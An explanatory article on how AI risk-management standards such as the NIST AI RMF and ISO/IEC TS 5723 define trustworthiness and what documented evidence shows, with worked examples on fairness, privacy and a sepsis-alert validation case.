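# Documentation and evidence for AI trustworthiness in risk-management standards

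## What the standards mean by a property, a record and evidence

A risk-management standard is a published set of rules or recommendations for working out what could go wrong in an activity, judging how serious it would be and deciding what to do about it. Standards for artificial intelligence (AI) also list properties that a trustworthy AI system should have, such as safety or resilience, and require or recommend that the organisation building or using the system keep records about those properties. The records may be test reports, risk assessments, minutes of approval meetings or logs of the system in operation. Buyers, auditors and regulators can seldom examine the system itself, so they rely on the records. What they can learn depends on how the standard defines each property and what the records contain.

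### Who writes the standards, and who has to follow them

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, is the main author of these standards in the United States. Congress directed it to produce a framework for managing AI risks, as NIST's *Advancing Artificial Intelligence* notes. NIST released version 1.0 on 26 January 2023, after a public request for information, several drafts for comment and workshops. Its web page *AI Risk Management Framework* describes the framework as voluntary and announces that a revision is under way. NIST does not certify compliance with the framework.

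International standards are developed by ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, and its counterpart for electrical technology, the IEC. ISO is a federation of national standards bodies. Technical committees draft its standards, and under the procedure described in ISO's *Quality management* (2026), every national body interested in a committee's subject has the right to be represented on it. The resulting standards are also voluntary, but they have different uses. *ISO 9000:2026*, an explainer from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), distinguishes ISO 9000, which supplies the vocabulary of quality management, from ISO 9001, which contains requirements that an organisation can be certified as meeting. The AI standards differ in a similar way. ISO/IEC TS 5723 is a vocabulary, ISO/IEC 23894 gives guidance on AI risk, and ISO/IEC 42001 contains requirements for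 how an organisation manages its AI, and outside auditors can certify that the organisation meets them.

Europe has its own standards bodies, chiefly CEN, the European Committee for Standardization, and its electrotechnical counterpart CENELEC, which often adopt international texts whole. CEN worked with ISO on the 2026 edition of ISO 9000, and the same text was published in Britain that May as BS EN ISO 9000:2026. The prefixes mark it as a British, European and international standard. The British edition, BSI's *Quality management* (2026), carries a notice that compliance "cannot confer immunity from legal obligations". But compliance with some standards does have legal effect under the EU AI Act, which is binding. A company that follows a European standard written to support the Act is presumed to meet the matching legal requirements, once the European Commission has cited that standard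 in the EU's Official Journal. The company may choose another route, but it then has to show for itself that it meets those requirements.

A certificate or presumption of conformity applies only to what the underlying standard covers. ISO 9001 and ISO/IEC 42001 are management-system standards, which cover how an organisation runs its processes, such as who is responsible for a risk and how often managers review it. A product standard covers how a product performs, and might set the longest time a system may take to restart after a crash. A company could plan for crashes, review the plan every year and pass its management-system audit even if its system takes a day to restart. A company with poor documentation could also sell an excellent system.

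Rules about processes can still be justified. AI systems do very different jobs and change with every update, so a single performance figure would suit few of them for long. But such rules leave the hard choices to the user of the standard. In *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models, Agentic AI*, Raza, Radwan and colleagues (2026) reviewed the ISO/IEC documents, the NIST framework and the EU AI Act and concluded that such frameworks typically prescribe no unified set of operational metrics. They think benchmark research has the opposite fault, offering detailed metrics with little connection to governance.

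Since an executive order of 29 September 2026, US federal agencies have mostly written "super intelligence" or "SI" instead of "AI", although *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) found both terms on departments' websites. *AI by any other name* (Dickey, 2026) explained that the order gives the new term the existing legal definition of AI and does not change older documents. The 2023 framework therefore still has "AI" in its title, while NIST (2026) issued a draft on attacks against machine learning as an "SI Report".

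### Trustworthiness and its characteristics

ISO/IEC's *Trustworthiness* (2022), the vocabulary TS 5723, provides the definition of trustworthiness that much of this field shares, the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way". A note to the definition links "verifiable" to measurement and to demonstration by objective evidence.

Under this definition, a system is trustworthy only if it meets people's expectations and someone can check that it does. Thorough documentation is not enough if the system falls short of those expectations. The definition doesn't specify whose expectations count or how high they must be, so a mediocre system can qualify if people expect little of it. The definition covers organisations as well as products and services, so "trustworthy" in a brochure may describe the company, the software or both.

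TS 5723 breaks trustworthiness down into characteristics and gives fifteen examples: accountability, accuracy, authenticity, availability, controllability, integrity, privacy, quality, reliability, resilience, robustness, safety, security, transparency and usability. Which characteristics matter depends on the product and the sector. BSI's *Trustworthiness* (2022), the British catalogue entry for the document, lists it as current but under review.

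NIST borrowed several of these definitions and sorted its own trustworthiness characteristics into seven groups. The table summarizes the account in *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of NIST's framework.

| Group | Short definition |
|---|---|
| Valid and reliable | Evidence confirms that the system suits its intended use, and it goes on performing as required for a stated time under stated conditions. |
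| Safe | Under defined conditions, the system does not put life, health, property or the environment in danger. |
| Secure and resilient | The system keeps out unauthorised access and use. It withstands unexpected events, degrades safely if it must and returns to normal. |
| Accountable and transparent | People who deal with the system can get information about it and its outputs, and someone answers for the results. |
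| Explainable and interpretable | People can learn how the system reaches its outputs, and what an output means given the system's purpose. |
| Privacy-enhanced | The system respects people's freedom from intrusion and their control over information about themselves. |
| Fair, with harmful bias managed | The organisation deals with discrimination and harmful bias, whether the source is an institution, a dataset or human judgment. |

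NIST's list includes explainability and fairness, which are not among the fifteen examples in TS 5723. ISO/IEC define controllability as the property that lets a human or another external agent intervene in a system's functioning. NIST has no separate group for controllability, but it includes the ability to shut a system down as one practical approach to safety.

ISO/IEC TS 5723 defines resilience in two ways. The governance definition includes quick recovery from a disruptive event. The systems definition covers maintaining functions and structure during change, and degrading gracefully when necessary, but not recovery. NIST adapted the systems definition and added the ability to return to normal function. Readers of a resilience claim therefore need to know which definition the company used, because a company whose software slows down gently under strain could claim resilience under the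 ISO/IEC systems definition without ever having checked whether the software restarts.

NIST treats validity and reliability as the basis for the other characteristics. It warns that addressing the characteristics one at a time will not make a system trustworthy, because improving one can weaken another. For example, a more interpretable model may be less accurate. NIST leaves the choice of metrics and their threshold values to human judgment, so two companies can both report on "reliability" while using different measurements and thresholds.

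Di Scala, Lathouwers and van Bekkum (2025), in *Bridging the AI Trustworthiness Gap between Functions and Norms*, argue that developers lack a way to translate norms into system designs. They cite earlier research which found that developers struggled to relate the requirements of the EU's data-protection law to technical implementations, and they expect the AI Act to cause the same trouble. They propose a common descriptive language that links each component of a system to the properties it supports or harms. In their example, a recommender might support robustness by behaving consistently but worsen bias by favouring items that are already popular. Their position paper presents an initial design without testing it, and they do not want the language to be used as a mark of approval.

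### Verification and validation

Once an organisation has turned a property into a requirement, it can check the system in two ways that are easy to confuse. Verification confirms by objective evidence that the system fulfils "specified requirements", in the wording that Gaia-X's *Verification*, a glossary entry from a European data-infrastructure association, takes from ISO/IEC 17000. Validation, in the ISO 9000 definition that NIST quotes, confirms by objective evidence that the system fulfils the requirements "for a specific intended use or application". (NIST quotes the 2015 edition, which the 2026 edition has since replaced.)

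Suppose an ambulance service uses an AI system to rank incoming calls by urgency, and the specification requires the system to be working again within five minutes of a server failure. Engineers switch off the server and the system restarts in four minutes, which verifies the requirement. Validation would check whether the system is fit for use in the control room. If the dispatchers cannot rank calls by hand, four minutes may be far too long for a caller whose heart has stopped, and the system would then be unfit for the job although it met its specification. A six-minute restart would fail verification, but it might do no harm in a control room with a well-rehearsed manual fallback.

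Validation is usually harder than verification because it requires knowledge of the setting where the system will be used. NIST therefore says that accuracy should be measured on test sets that represent the conditions of expected use, and that the documentation should include details of the test method. NIST calls all this work TEVV, for test, evaluation, verification and validation.

### Four kinds of content in a record

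Some material in a file does not come from TEVV. The *Record* entry in a glossary hosted by NIST uses the ISO 9000:2015 definition, a "document with observations, statements of results achieved, or evidence of activities performed". The last phrase is broad enough to include signed minutes, which are evidence that a meeting took place but may contain no information about the system discussed.

Information is evidence for a claim if it makes the claim more likely to be true, and evidence against it if it makes the claim less likely. One way to gauge the strength of an entry in a file is to compare the chance of finding it there if the claim is true with the chance of finding it if the claim is false. The further apart these chances are, the more the entry should change a reader's confidence in the claim. If they are equal, the entry has no bearing on it. By this measure, the contents of a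 record fall into four kinds, in rising order of strength. The ambulance service's file might contain all four for the claim "the system recovers from failure".

| Kind of content | Sample entry |
|---|---|
| A statement that a process exists | "We have a recovery plan, and a manager reviews it every year." |
| A description of the system | "A standby server in another building holds a copy of the system and takes over when the main server stops responding." |
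| A test result | "On 3 March our engineers shut down the main server 20 times. Service returned every time, after four minutes at most." |
| A test result that someone else can reproduce | The same result, together with the software version, the server settings, the volume of calls during the test, the shutdown script, the raw logs and the pass mark that the engineers set beforehand. |

The statement about the recovery plan is weak evidence that the system recovers, because the service could truthfully write it either way. It has a little value, since organisations that plan for failure probably handle it better on average, but it describes the managers' conduct rather than the system's behaviour.

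The description of the standby server is the first item in the file about the system itself. An engineer can use it to see how recovery is meant to work and to look for gaps, such as a power supply that both servers share, but cannot tell from it whether the switch to the standby works. A description can still be enough to reject a claim. If the drawings showed one server and no copy of the system anywhere, the engineer would not need a test to doubt that service would survive the loss of that server.

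The test result is the first entry that would have been different if the system had failed to recover. Even so, 20 successful recoveries are compatible with a fairly high failure rate. If the shutdowns were independent trials, a system that failed to recover 14% of the time would have about a 5% chance of passing all 20 (0.86^20 ≈ 0.05). The test also covers only one kind of failure, and the system might not recover from a lost network connection or a corrupted database. Finally, the reader has to rely on the engineers' account of what they did and trust that they didn't leave out any failed runs.

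Recording the details of the set-up removes much of that dependence, because an outsider can then rerun the test and compare results. Raza and colleagues note that the same language model can get different scores on the same questions depending on whether the tester reads off the probabilities the model assigns to each answer or has it write an answer out, and that written answers vary with settings such as the random seed. A score reported without these details is therefore hard to check. Under their framework, each result should have an accountable source and be recorded in enough detail for others to reproduce it. They acknowledge that the framework still needs empirical validation in real deployments.

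A record detailed enough for others to reproduce a result also does not show that anyone has done so. Years may pass before anyone reruns the test, and until then an error in the script or the logs can go unnoticed.

A record can rank highly as evidence without settling validation. Even if the ambulance service published every detail of its 20 shutdowns and an outside laboratory got the same four-minute result, the five-minute limit might still be wrong for the control room. A strong record can also be unfavourable. If the system had failed to come back in six of the 20 trials, the same careful documentation would be good evidence that it does not recover reliably, but a checklist item that only required a recovery test to be on file would still be ticked.

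## The NIST framework: seven characteristics as documented outcomes

The Core, the working part of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, is a list of 72 short statements, each describing an outcome an organisation should achieve, such as having a way to keep an inventory of its AI systems. The statements use different verbs for the seven characteristics of trustworthiness. For example, an organisation should demonstrate that its system is safe, but it need only examine and document the privacy risks. The framework contains no tests or pass marks. Two companies that both follow it can therefore end up with very different amounts of evidence.

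### Four functions and 72 subcategories

NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides the statements, which NIST calls subcategories, among four functions. Govern has 19, which cover the organisation's policies, its training, who is accountable for decisions and how it retires old systems. Map has 18, which describe the system's context, including its purpose, its users, the harm it could do and how much risk the organisation is prepared to accept (its risk tolerance). Measure has 22, which cover testing and monitoring. Manage has 13, which cover what to do about the results, from deciding whether to deploy the system to switching it off if it doesn't work as intended.

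The ambulance service with the call-ranking system could take a single risk through all four functions. Under Govern, it names the manager responsible for the system. Under Map, its staff record how often the system might rank a cardiac arrest too low, what the consequences would be and how often they would tolerate it. Under Measure, they choose a metric, perhaps the share of cardiac arrests that the system puts in the top class, and test the system on past calls. Under Manage, they decide whether the result is good enough to use the system in the control room. NIST expects users to repeat the cycle as circumstances change. Once governance is in place, they can take the other functions in any order, and they can adopt only some of the subcategories.

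Documenting something is part of the outcome in 37 of the framework's 72 subcategories, including 15 of the 18 under Map. The organisation has to demonstrate something about the system's performance in only three, all under Measure.

### The outcomes under Measure

The table lists MEASURE 1.1, on choosing metrics, and MEASURE 2.1 to 2.13, on evaluating the system. Words in quotation marks are NIST's. The last column gives the evidence a reader could reasonably expect to find for each outcome.

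| No. | Subject | Wording | Evidence implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | Choice of metrics | The organisation selects metrics "starting with the most significant AI risks" and documents what it will not or cannot measure. | A ranked list of risks, a metric for each and reasons for any gap |
| 2.1 | Test methods | Test sets, metrics and details of tools "are documented". | Enough detail for another team to repeat the tests |
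| 2.2 | Tests on people | Evaluations meet the applicable rules and "are representative of the relevant population". | Consent records and a comparison of the participants with the expected users |
| 2.3 | Performance | Performance or assurance criteria are measured and "demonstrated for conditions similar to deployment setting(s)". | Results from a realistic setting, with a list of the ways it differs from the real one |
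| 2.4 | Behaviour in use | The system's functions and behaviour "are monitored when in production". | Logs and alerts from the live system |
| 2.5 | Validity and reliability | The system "is demonstrated to be valid and reliable". | Test results for the intended use, and the conditions beyond which they may not hold |
| 2.6 | Safety | The system "is demonstrated to be safe", stays within the risk tolerance and can fail safely. | A stated tolerance, stress tests and response times after failures |
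| 2.7 | Security and resilience | Both "are evaluated and documented". | Results of simulated attacks and recovery tests |
| 2.8 | Transparency and accountability | The associated risks "are examined and documented". | An analysis of who can get information about the system and who answers for it |
| 2.9 | Explainability and interpretability | The model is "explained, validated, and documented", and its output is interpreted in context. | A description of the model and tests of whether the explanations are accurate |
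| 2.10 | Privacy | Privacy risk "is examined and documented". | An account of what personal data the system holds and who could extract it |
| 2.11 | Fairness and bias | Both "are evaluated and results are documented". | Error rates for each group of people affected |
| 2.12 | Environmental impact | Impact and sustainability "are assessed and documented". | Estimates of energy use, water use and emissions |
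| 2.13 | The measurements themselves | The effectiveness of metrics and processes is "evaluated and documented". | A review of whether the metrics caught the errors that mattered |

NIST does not define the verbs in the Core, so readers have to take them in their ordinary sense. A company can demonstrate that a system is safe only if the evidence supports that conclusion. If the test results are unfavourable, the company has not achieved the outcome in MEASURE 2.6, however carefully it documents them. The same applies to validity and reliability under MEASURE 2.5.

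A company that evaluates its system's resilience and documents the findings has reached the outcome in MEASURE 2.7, even if the system turns out to be fragile. A report of six failed recoveries in 20 trials would satisfy the outcome as fully as a report of 20 successes. A supplier's claim in a sales brochure that it "meets MEASURE 2.7" is therefore almost no evidence that the system is resilient, and a buyer needs the results of the evaluation to judge that.

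"Examined" is even weaker, and for transparency and privacy the organisation examines the risks rather than the system. A lawyer and an engineer could do that in an afternoon with a diagram of where the data goes, without running any tests. This is enough to find some faults, such as the company storing callers' home addresses for no reason. But the diagram will not show whether a stranger can get those addresses out of a trained model by asking it the right questions.

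The stronger verbs also have a weakness, because NIST does not specify who must be convinced. MEASURE 1.3 calls for "internal experts who did not serve as front-line developers", independent assessors, or both, so a company can demonstrate safety to its own staff.

The Core as a whole connects evaluation findings to decisions. Under MANAGE 1.1, the organisation determines whether the system achieves its purpose and whether deployment should proceed, and NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023) advises safely stopping development and deployment when a system presents unacceptable risk. But the framework allows a company to adopt MEASURE 2.7 without MANAGE 1.1, which breaks that connection.

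### Leaving a characteristic unmeasured

MEASURE 1.1 also lets an organisation leave a risk or characteristic unmeasured, provided that it "properly" documents the fact. The phrase "will not – or cannot – be measured" covers both cases where no workable method exists and cases where an organisation chooses not to use one because it costs too much, takes too long or might produce an unwelcome answer.

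NIST's *Measure*, the part of the companion Playbook that covers this function, also suggests that organisations justify leaving a characteristic unmeasured. If the file says "We have not tested recovery from a corrupted database because we have no second copy to test on", a buyer can judge the reason and perhaps pay for the second copy. If it says only "Resilience: not measured", the buyer learns just that there is a gap, though even that is better than a file that never mentions resilience.

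An unmeasured characteristic may still be satisfactory, since NIST points out that a risk nobody can measure is not necessarily high or low. But NIST also describes trustworthiness as "only as strong as its weakest characteristics", and a company that has skipped one characteristic cannot know whether it was the weakest. The option not to measure a characteristic also fits awkwardly with MEASURE 2.5 and 2.6. A company that documents its decision not to measure safety has complied with MEASURE 1.1 but has no evidence to demonstrate safety under 2.6. It can still leave 2.6 out of the subcategories it selects and describe itself as a user of the framework.

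### Evidence for fairness

Even after an organisation has decided to measure fairness, its choice of metric can matter a lot. The Playbook suggests first identifying the kinds of harm, such as denying people a service or giving them a worse one, and the groups that might be harmed, including people who belong to more than one group. It then suggests breaking down error rates by group (disaggregated evaluation) and applying a fairness metric.

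Suppose the ambulance service compares callers who speak through an interpreter with those who do not. The figures below are invented.

| | Without an interpreter | With an interpreter |
|---|---|---|
| Calls | 1,000 | 100 |
| Calls that were truly urgent | 200 | 40 |
| Urgent calls that the system flagged | 180 (90%) | 24 (60%) |
| Non-urgent calls that the system flagged | 80 of 800 (10%) | 2 of 60 (3%) |
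| All calls that the system flagged | 260 (26%) | 26 (26%) |

Across all callers, the system catches 204 of 240 urgent calls, or 85%. Reporting only that figure would hide that the system misses four in ten urgent calls from people who need an interpreter.

The Playbook names several fairness metrics, which give different results for this system. Demographic parity holds when the system flags the same share of each group. Here it flags 26% of both, so it meets this criterion. Equal opportunity holds when the system catches the same share of truly urgent calls in each group, but here the shares differ by 30 percentage points. Equalized odds requires equal false alarm rates as well as equal catch rates, and the system meets neither requirement.

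The company can't escape the choice by satisfying every metric. If *p* is the share of a group's calls that are truly urgent, the share that the system flags is

flagged = (catch rate × *p*) + (false alarm rate × (1 − *p*)).

If both groups have the same catch rate and the same false alarm rate, as equalized odds requires, the shares flagged will differ by (catch rate − false alarm rate) × (difference in *p*). With *p* at 20% for one group and 40% for the other, this difference is zero only if the catch rate equals the false alarm rate, which means the system does no better than flagging calls at random. Any useful system must therefore fail one of the two metrics here. For an ambulance service, equal opportunity looks like the better choice, because the worst harm is to people with real emergencies whom the system doesn't flag.

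NIST leaves that choice to the user. It suggests that organisations develop metrics for their own context with the communities affected, define acceptable differences between groups and decide in advance what to do if a difference exceeds the limit, but it sets no limit itself. Error rates for small groups are also imprecise. With only 40 urgent calls in the second column, a 95% confidence interval for the catch rate runs from roughly 45% to 75%, so the file should include the counts as well as the percentages. A system with good error rates can still be unfair. NIST gives the example of a system whose predictions are roughly balanced across demographic groups but which people with disabilities cannot use.

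### Evidence for privacy

The Playbook names more exact privacy measures than the verb "examined" suggests. The first is k-anonymity. A table of personal records is k-anonymous if every record matches at least k − 1 others on the details an outsider might already know. If the ambulance service publishes call records showing age band, district and month, with k = 5, then anyone who looks up a neighbour by those details will find at least five matching records and can't tell which is the neighbour's.

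That protection fails if all five records show an overdose, because the outsider then learns the diagnosis without picking out the record. Two refinements on NIST's list address this. Under l-diversity, each such set of records must contain at least l well-represented values of the sensitive detail. Under t-closeness, the distribution of those values in each set must be within a distance t of their distribution in the whole table. Anyone who holds the table can compute all three figures quickly, so they are good evidence about the table, but they are no evidence about a model trained on the original calls. A language model might repeat a caller's address word for word even if the published table is k-anonymous.

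Differential privacy is a property of a procedure rather than a table. The procedure, which might publish statistics or train a model, adds random noise so that its output would be almost as likely if any one person's record were missing. Formally, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and any set S of possible outputs, a procedure M satisfies

P(M(D) in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) in S).

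The number ε (epsilon) determines how strong the guarantee is. At ε = 0.1, including one person's record can raise the probability of any result by a factor of at most about 1.1. At ε = 10 the limit is about 22,000, so the theoretical guarantee protects almost nobody. Epsilons add up across releases, so ten releases at 0.1 each give only the weaker guarantee of ε = 1. To be strong evidence, a file entry such as "We use differential privacy" would therefore also need to include ε, the total over all releases, the proof that the method achieves it, and the code, since a programming error can cancel the guarantee without any visible sign.

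NIST suggests that organisations work with privacy experts, users and others to choose differential privacy metrics that suit their setting, but again sets no figure. It warns that privacy techniques can reduce accuracy when data are sparse, which can affect fairness. In the ambulance figures, noise that barely changes a statistic based on 200 urgent calls could badly distort one based on 40.

### How a Playbook entry works

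All these suggestions come from the Playbook, which has an entry for every subcategory. Each entry under Measure has a short explanation of the subject, then a list of suggested actions, several questions under the line "Organizations can document the following", and finally resources and references.

The actions and the questions lead to different kinds of record. Under MEASURE 2.10, one suggested action is to quantify how easily someone could identify individuals in the data, using k-anonymity and related measures. The questions are much looser. A company could answer one of them, "What assessments has the entity conducted on data security and privacy impacts", with the title of a memo. Carrying out the actions will give a company results to record. If it skips them and only answers the questions, its answers may contain no new information about the system.

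NIST does not label each question with its source, but the resources listed beneath give a good idea of where the questions came from. Nearly every entry lists the AI accountability framework of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, and the AI ethics framework of the US intelligence community. The wording also shifts between "the entity", "this AI" and "your organization", which is consistent with a collection assembled from several documents. An auditor who puts such a question to an agency can reject a vague answer and demand the test logs, but a company filling in the Playbook alone has to judge its own answers.

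The same questions recur across entries. "What testing, if any, has the entity conducted on the AI system" appears, with small variations, in the entries for the choice of metrics, performance, validity, safety, and security and resilience. Another question, on how often to check whether the system is "still accurate, unbiased, explainable, etc.", appears in six entries. The repetition makes some sense, because a single stress test may well bear on both safety and resilience. But a company could also paste one paragraph about an accuracy test into all five entries on testing, even though it would be irrelevant to resilience. Because the question includes "if any", a company could also answer it fully by reporting that it has done no testing.

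### How suggestions become checklists

NIST describes the Playbook as "neither a checklist nor set of steps to be followed in its entirety" and says organisations can use as many or as few of its suggestions as they like. Some people still have good reasons to want a checklist. A compliance manager with four frameworks to satisfy doesn't want to write four sets of documents, and a buyer with 30 suppliers wants to compare their answers.

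The usual tool is a crosswalk, a table that pairs the items in one standard with those in another. The Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM)* (2026) pairs the NIST outcomes with numbered controls from the framework's own catalogue, which companies use to manage cybersecurity and data protection. It labels each match by type, such as subset or overlap, and gives it a score. GOVERN 1, the outcome that policies on AI risk are in place, transparent and "implemented effectively", overlaps with control GOV-02 at a score of 8. The 2025 edition titles that control "Publishing Cybersecurity & Data Protection Documentation".

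A company can publish documentation without implementing anything effectively. The crosswalk reflects this by describing the match as an overlap and listing other controls alongside it. The score of 8 measures how closely two texts correspond, not how well any company performs. Once someone loads the table into compliance software, each control is likely to get an owner, a due date, a file upload field and a checkbox. The "overlap" qualification can easily be lost at that stage, and a manager will see a tick beside GOVERN 1.

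Legislation can give those ticks legal value. Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have required companies to run risk-management programmes aligned with the NIST framework or ISO/IEC 42001, according to LawFuel, a legal news site. Companies that followed either standard would also have received a rebuttable presumption, according to the vendor GLACIS (2026), meaning that a court would have assumed they had taken reasonable care unless the other side proved otherwise. A company relying on the NIST framework for this presumption would have had to prove that it followed the framework. Because users can apply as much or as little of that framework as they choose, the safest course would have been to document something under every heading.

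None of this took effect. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) reports that the governor signed a replacement on 14 May 2026. The new law drops both the compulsory programmes and the presumption. It focuses on transparency, documentation and consumer rights when automated tools materially influence decisions on matters such as jobs and housing, and it applies from 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by x.AI delays it. The privacy advocacy group EPIC objects in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) that the legislature removed important safety and testing requirements. It is hard to know how much protection the programmes would have given, since that would have depended on whether companies included test results or policies in them.

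Even after the repeal, businesses face pressure to show that they use a framework. In *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), the law firm Goodwin expects them to keep using governance frameworks and standards to demonstrate reasonable care. A separate NIST draft, the Cyber AI Profile, adds AI priorities to the agency's cybersecurity framework. Crowell & Moring's *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* suggests that the profile could become a de facto benchmark for regulators, federal agencies and plaintiffs. If so, voluntary guidance that no legislature voted on would influence what courts expect of a careful company.

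### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

NIST has a reasonable case for leaving so much open. In *Framing Risk*, it argues that a flexible framework can address new risks as they emerge, which matters when people keep finding new uses for AI and the effects are hard to foresee. It also reports a lack of consensus on robust and verifiable ways to measure risk and trustworthiness. A fixed metric chosen in 2023 might have been wrong from the start, and companies can game a metric once they know they will be judged by it.

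The same flexibility lets an organisation set the risk limit its own systems are judged against. NIST states that the framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance". Organisations should follow existing laws and the rules of their sector, and where there are none they "should define reasonable risk tolerance". NIST does not define "reasonable". This matters most for safety, because MEASURE 2.6 defines a safe system partly as one whose remaining risk stays within the tolerance. Suppose two ambulance services buy the same software, and it misses 2% of cardiac arrests. If one service tolerates 3% and the other 1%, only the first can report that the risk is within its tolerance, even though callers to both face the same danger and had no say in either figure.

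Outside experts and affected communities might correct this, but their involvement depends on the same judgment, because under MEASURE 1.3 organisations consult them "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance". A company that tolerates more risk may therefore see less need to consult the people who would bear it.

The argument for flexibility is much stronger for metrics than for tolerances. Nobody yet knows the best way to measure many of these characteristics, and a company may know its own system better than any regulator does. But technical knowledge gives the company no special authority to decide how many missed cardiac arrests are acceptable. Even without an outside limit, a modest rule that organisations set and date their tolerances before seeing the test results would help. MAP 1.5 already has organisations determine and document their tolerances, but NIST allows the functions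 to be performed in any order, so a company can measure first and then decide what it will accept.

### Does using the framework make systems more trustworthy?

In *Effectiveness of the AI RMF* (2023), NIST promises to evaluate the framework later and look for ways to measure any "bottom-line improvements" in how trustworthy AI systems are. It encourages users to check periodically whether the framework has improved their ability to manage risks. It also lists nine benefits they can expect, including better processes, clearer policies, a stronger culture and more capacity for testing. All nine are improvements in the organisation or its knowledge. The list does not include a lower rate of failures, which is presumably what most people hope to get from the framework.

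NIST also listed measuring the framework's effectiveness among the ten top priorities in its roadmap, along with guidance on setting reasonable risk tolerances, but cautioned that its involvement would depend partly on resources. The chapter and the roadmap now carry notices that the framework is being updated, and both still describe the evaluation as future work. The evaluation would be difficult because companies choose whether to use the framework, and careful companies are probably more likely to do so. Their systems might therefore fail less often even if the framework contributed nothing. Researchers would need to count failures, rather than documents, in comparable systems over time, before and after their makers adopted the framework.

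### The revision and the profiles

NIST is now revising the framework in response to the White House AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025. According to a note that the agency has added to its *Executive Summary* (2023), the plan tasked it with eliminating references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. In the Core, the obvious candidates are GOVERN 3, on diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility in the workforce, and MAP 1.2, on the demographic diversity of the people who establish a system's context. The Core does not mention misinformation or climate change by name, though MEASURE 2.12 covers environmental impact. NIST's note does not list bias or discrimination among the subjects to be removed, so MEASURE 2.11 could remain.

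Version 1.0 remains in use until NIST finishes revising the framework. The agency had planned to update the Playbook about twice a year, but it will now wait for the revision. Contracts and crosswalks that cite "MEASURE 2.12" should name the version, because the new version may reassign or drop that number.

NIST has extended the framework through profiles, which apply it to a particular technology or sector. The Generative AI Profile of July 2024 covers systems that produce text, images and other content. *NIST AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 + Generative AI Profile*, an unofficial guide, lists its 12 risks. They include confabulation (confidently producing false statements), help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and problems in the value chain, meaning the models, data and software that a company takes from others. According to *NIST*, a page from an organisation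 that contributed to the profile, it offers more than 200 actions tied to the framework. This detail gives companies more specific things to test for, such as confabulation, whereas a general entry on validity might lead them to measure only accuracy. The actions are still suggestions, though some companies may treat them as a long checklist.

A profile for critical infrastructure is at an earlier stage. NIST released a concept note for it on 7 April 2026 and intends the profile to guide infrastructure operators towards specific risk-management practices for AI. NIST's topic page *Super intelligence* (2017), last modified on 30 September 2026, still links to the concept note.

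## Validity: a sepsis alert whose reported accuracy did not hold in a new hospital

MEASURE 2.5 calls for a demonstration that the system is valid and reliable, and for a record of how far the results hold beyond the conditions in which the developers built it. A sepsis alert used in hundreds of American hospitals shows why that record matters. The developer reported respectable test results, but when researchers at one hospital checked the alert on their own patients, it missed two-thirds of those with sepsis.

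### What NIST asks for

In the Playbook entry for MEASURE 2.5, NIST suggests that organisations define the conditions under which they will validate a system and then check several forms of validity. One example of such a system is a model meant to warn of sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs.

Construct validity means the test measures the concept it claims to measure. If the developers count a patient as having sepsis whenever the hospital's bill lists it, they are testing how well the model predicts a billing code. Internal validity means nothing else explains the result. A model might seem to predict sepsis when it is only detecting that a doctor has already ordered antibiotics. External validity means the result carries over to other settings, such as a hospital with sicker patients.

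Much of the evidence comes from two neighbouring outcomes, MEASURE 2.2 on representative test data and MEASURE 2.3 on realistic test conditions. Under MEASURE 2.3, NIST suggests measuring false positives and false negatives against what happened where the system is used. The Playbook warns that AI systems "do not transfer well outside of the training environment", so organisations will need local evaluations.

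### The developer's figures and the Michigan study

Epic Systems sells software for electronic patient records. In 2018 it released the Epic Sepsis Model, which calculated a risk score for each patient every 15 minutes and alerted staff when the score reached a threshold. Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic had developed and validated the model on data from 405,000 patient encounters.

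Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites, as Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) note in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who does not. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. The AUC covers every possible alert threshold, so it doesn't depend on which one a hospital chooses.

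In June 2021, Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an independent test of the Epic Sepsis Model in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. They used past records from 38,455 stays by 27,697 patients at the university's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019 (HealthDay, *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question*, 2021). The model's AUC was 0.63. The researchers also counted the alerts at a threshold score of 6, within the range Epic recommended. The table gives the results, with some cells calculated by subtraction from the published figures.

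| | Sepsis | No sepsis | All stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The table gives three measures. Sensitivity, the medical name for the catch rate, is the share of sepsis cases that set off an alert, which was 33% (843 of 2,552). Specificity is the share of stays without sepsis that did not set one off, which was 83%, so the false alarm rate was 17%. The positive predictive value is the share of alerts that were correct, which was 12% (843 of 6,971). Staff would have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

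The alert did better than chance. It flagged 18% of all stays and caught 33% of the sepsis cases, while flagging the same number of stays at random would have caught 18%. But clinicians were already treating many of the patients it caught. Only 183 of the sepsis patients it flagged had not received antibiotics in time.

### Why the two sets of figures differed

The move to a new hospital only partly explains the lower accuracy. In *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, an article from the University of Michigan's health policy institute (IHPI), Singh pointed to how Epic had defined sepsis. Epic had used billing codes to decide which patients had it, although hospitals and departments bill differently. It had also dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. The model was therefore learning to predict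 sepsis that clinicians had recognised, at the time they recognised it. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to the one federal health agencies use and removed scores from after a clinician had intervened.

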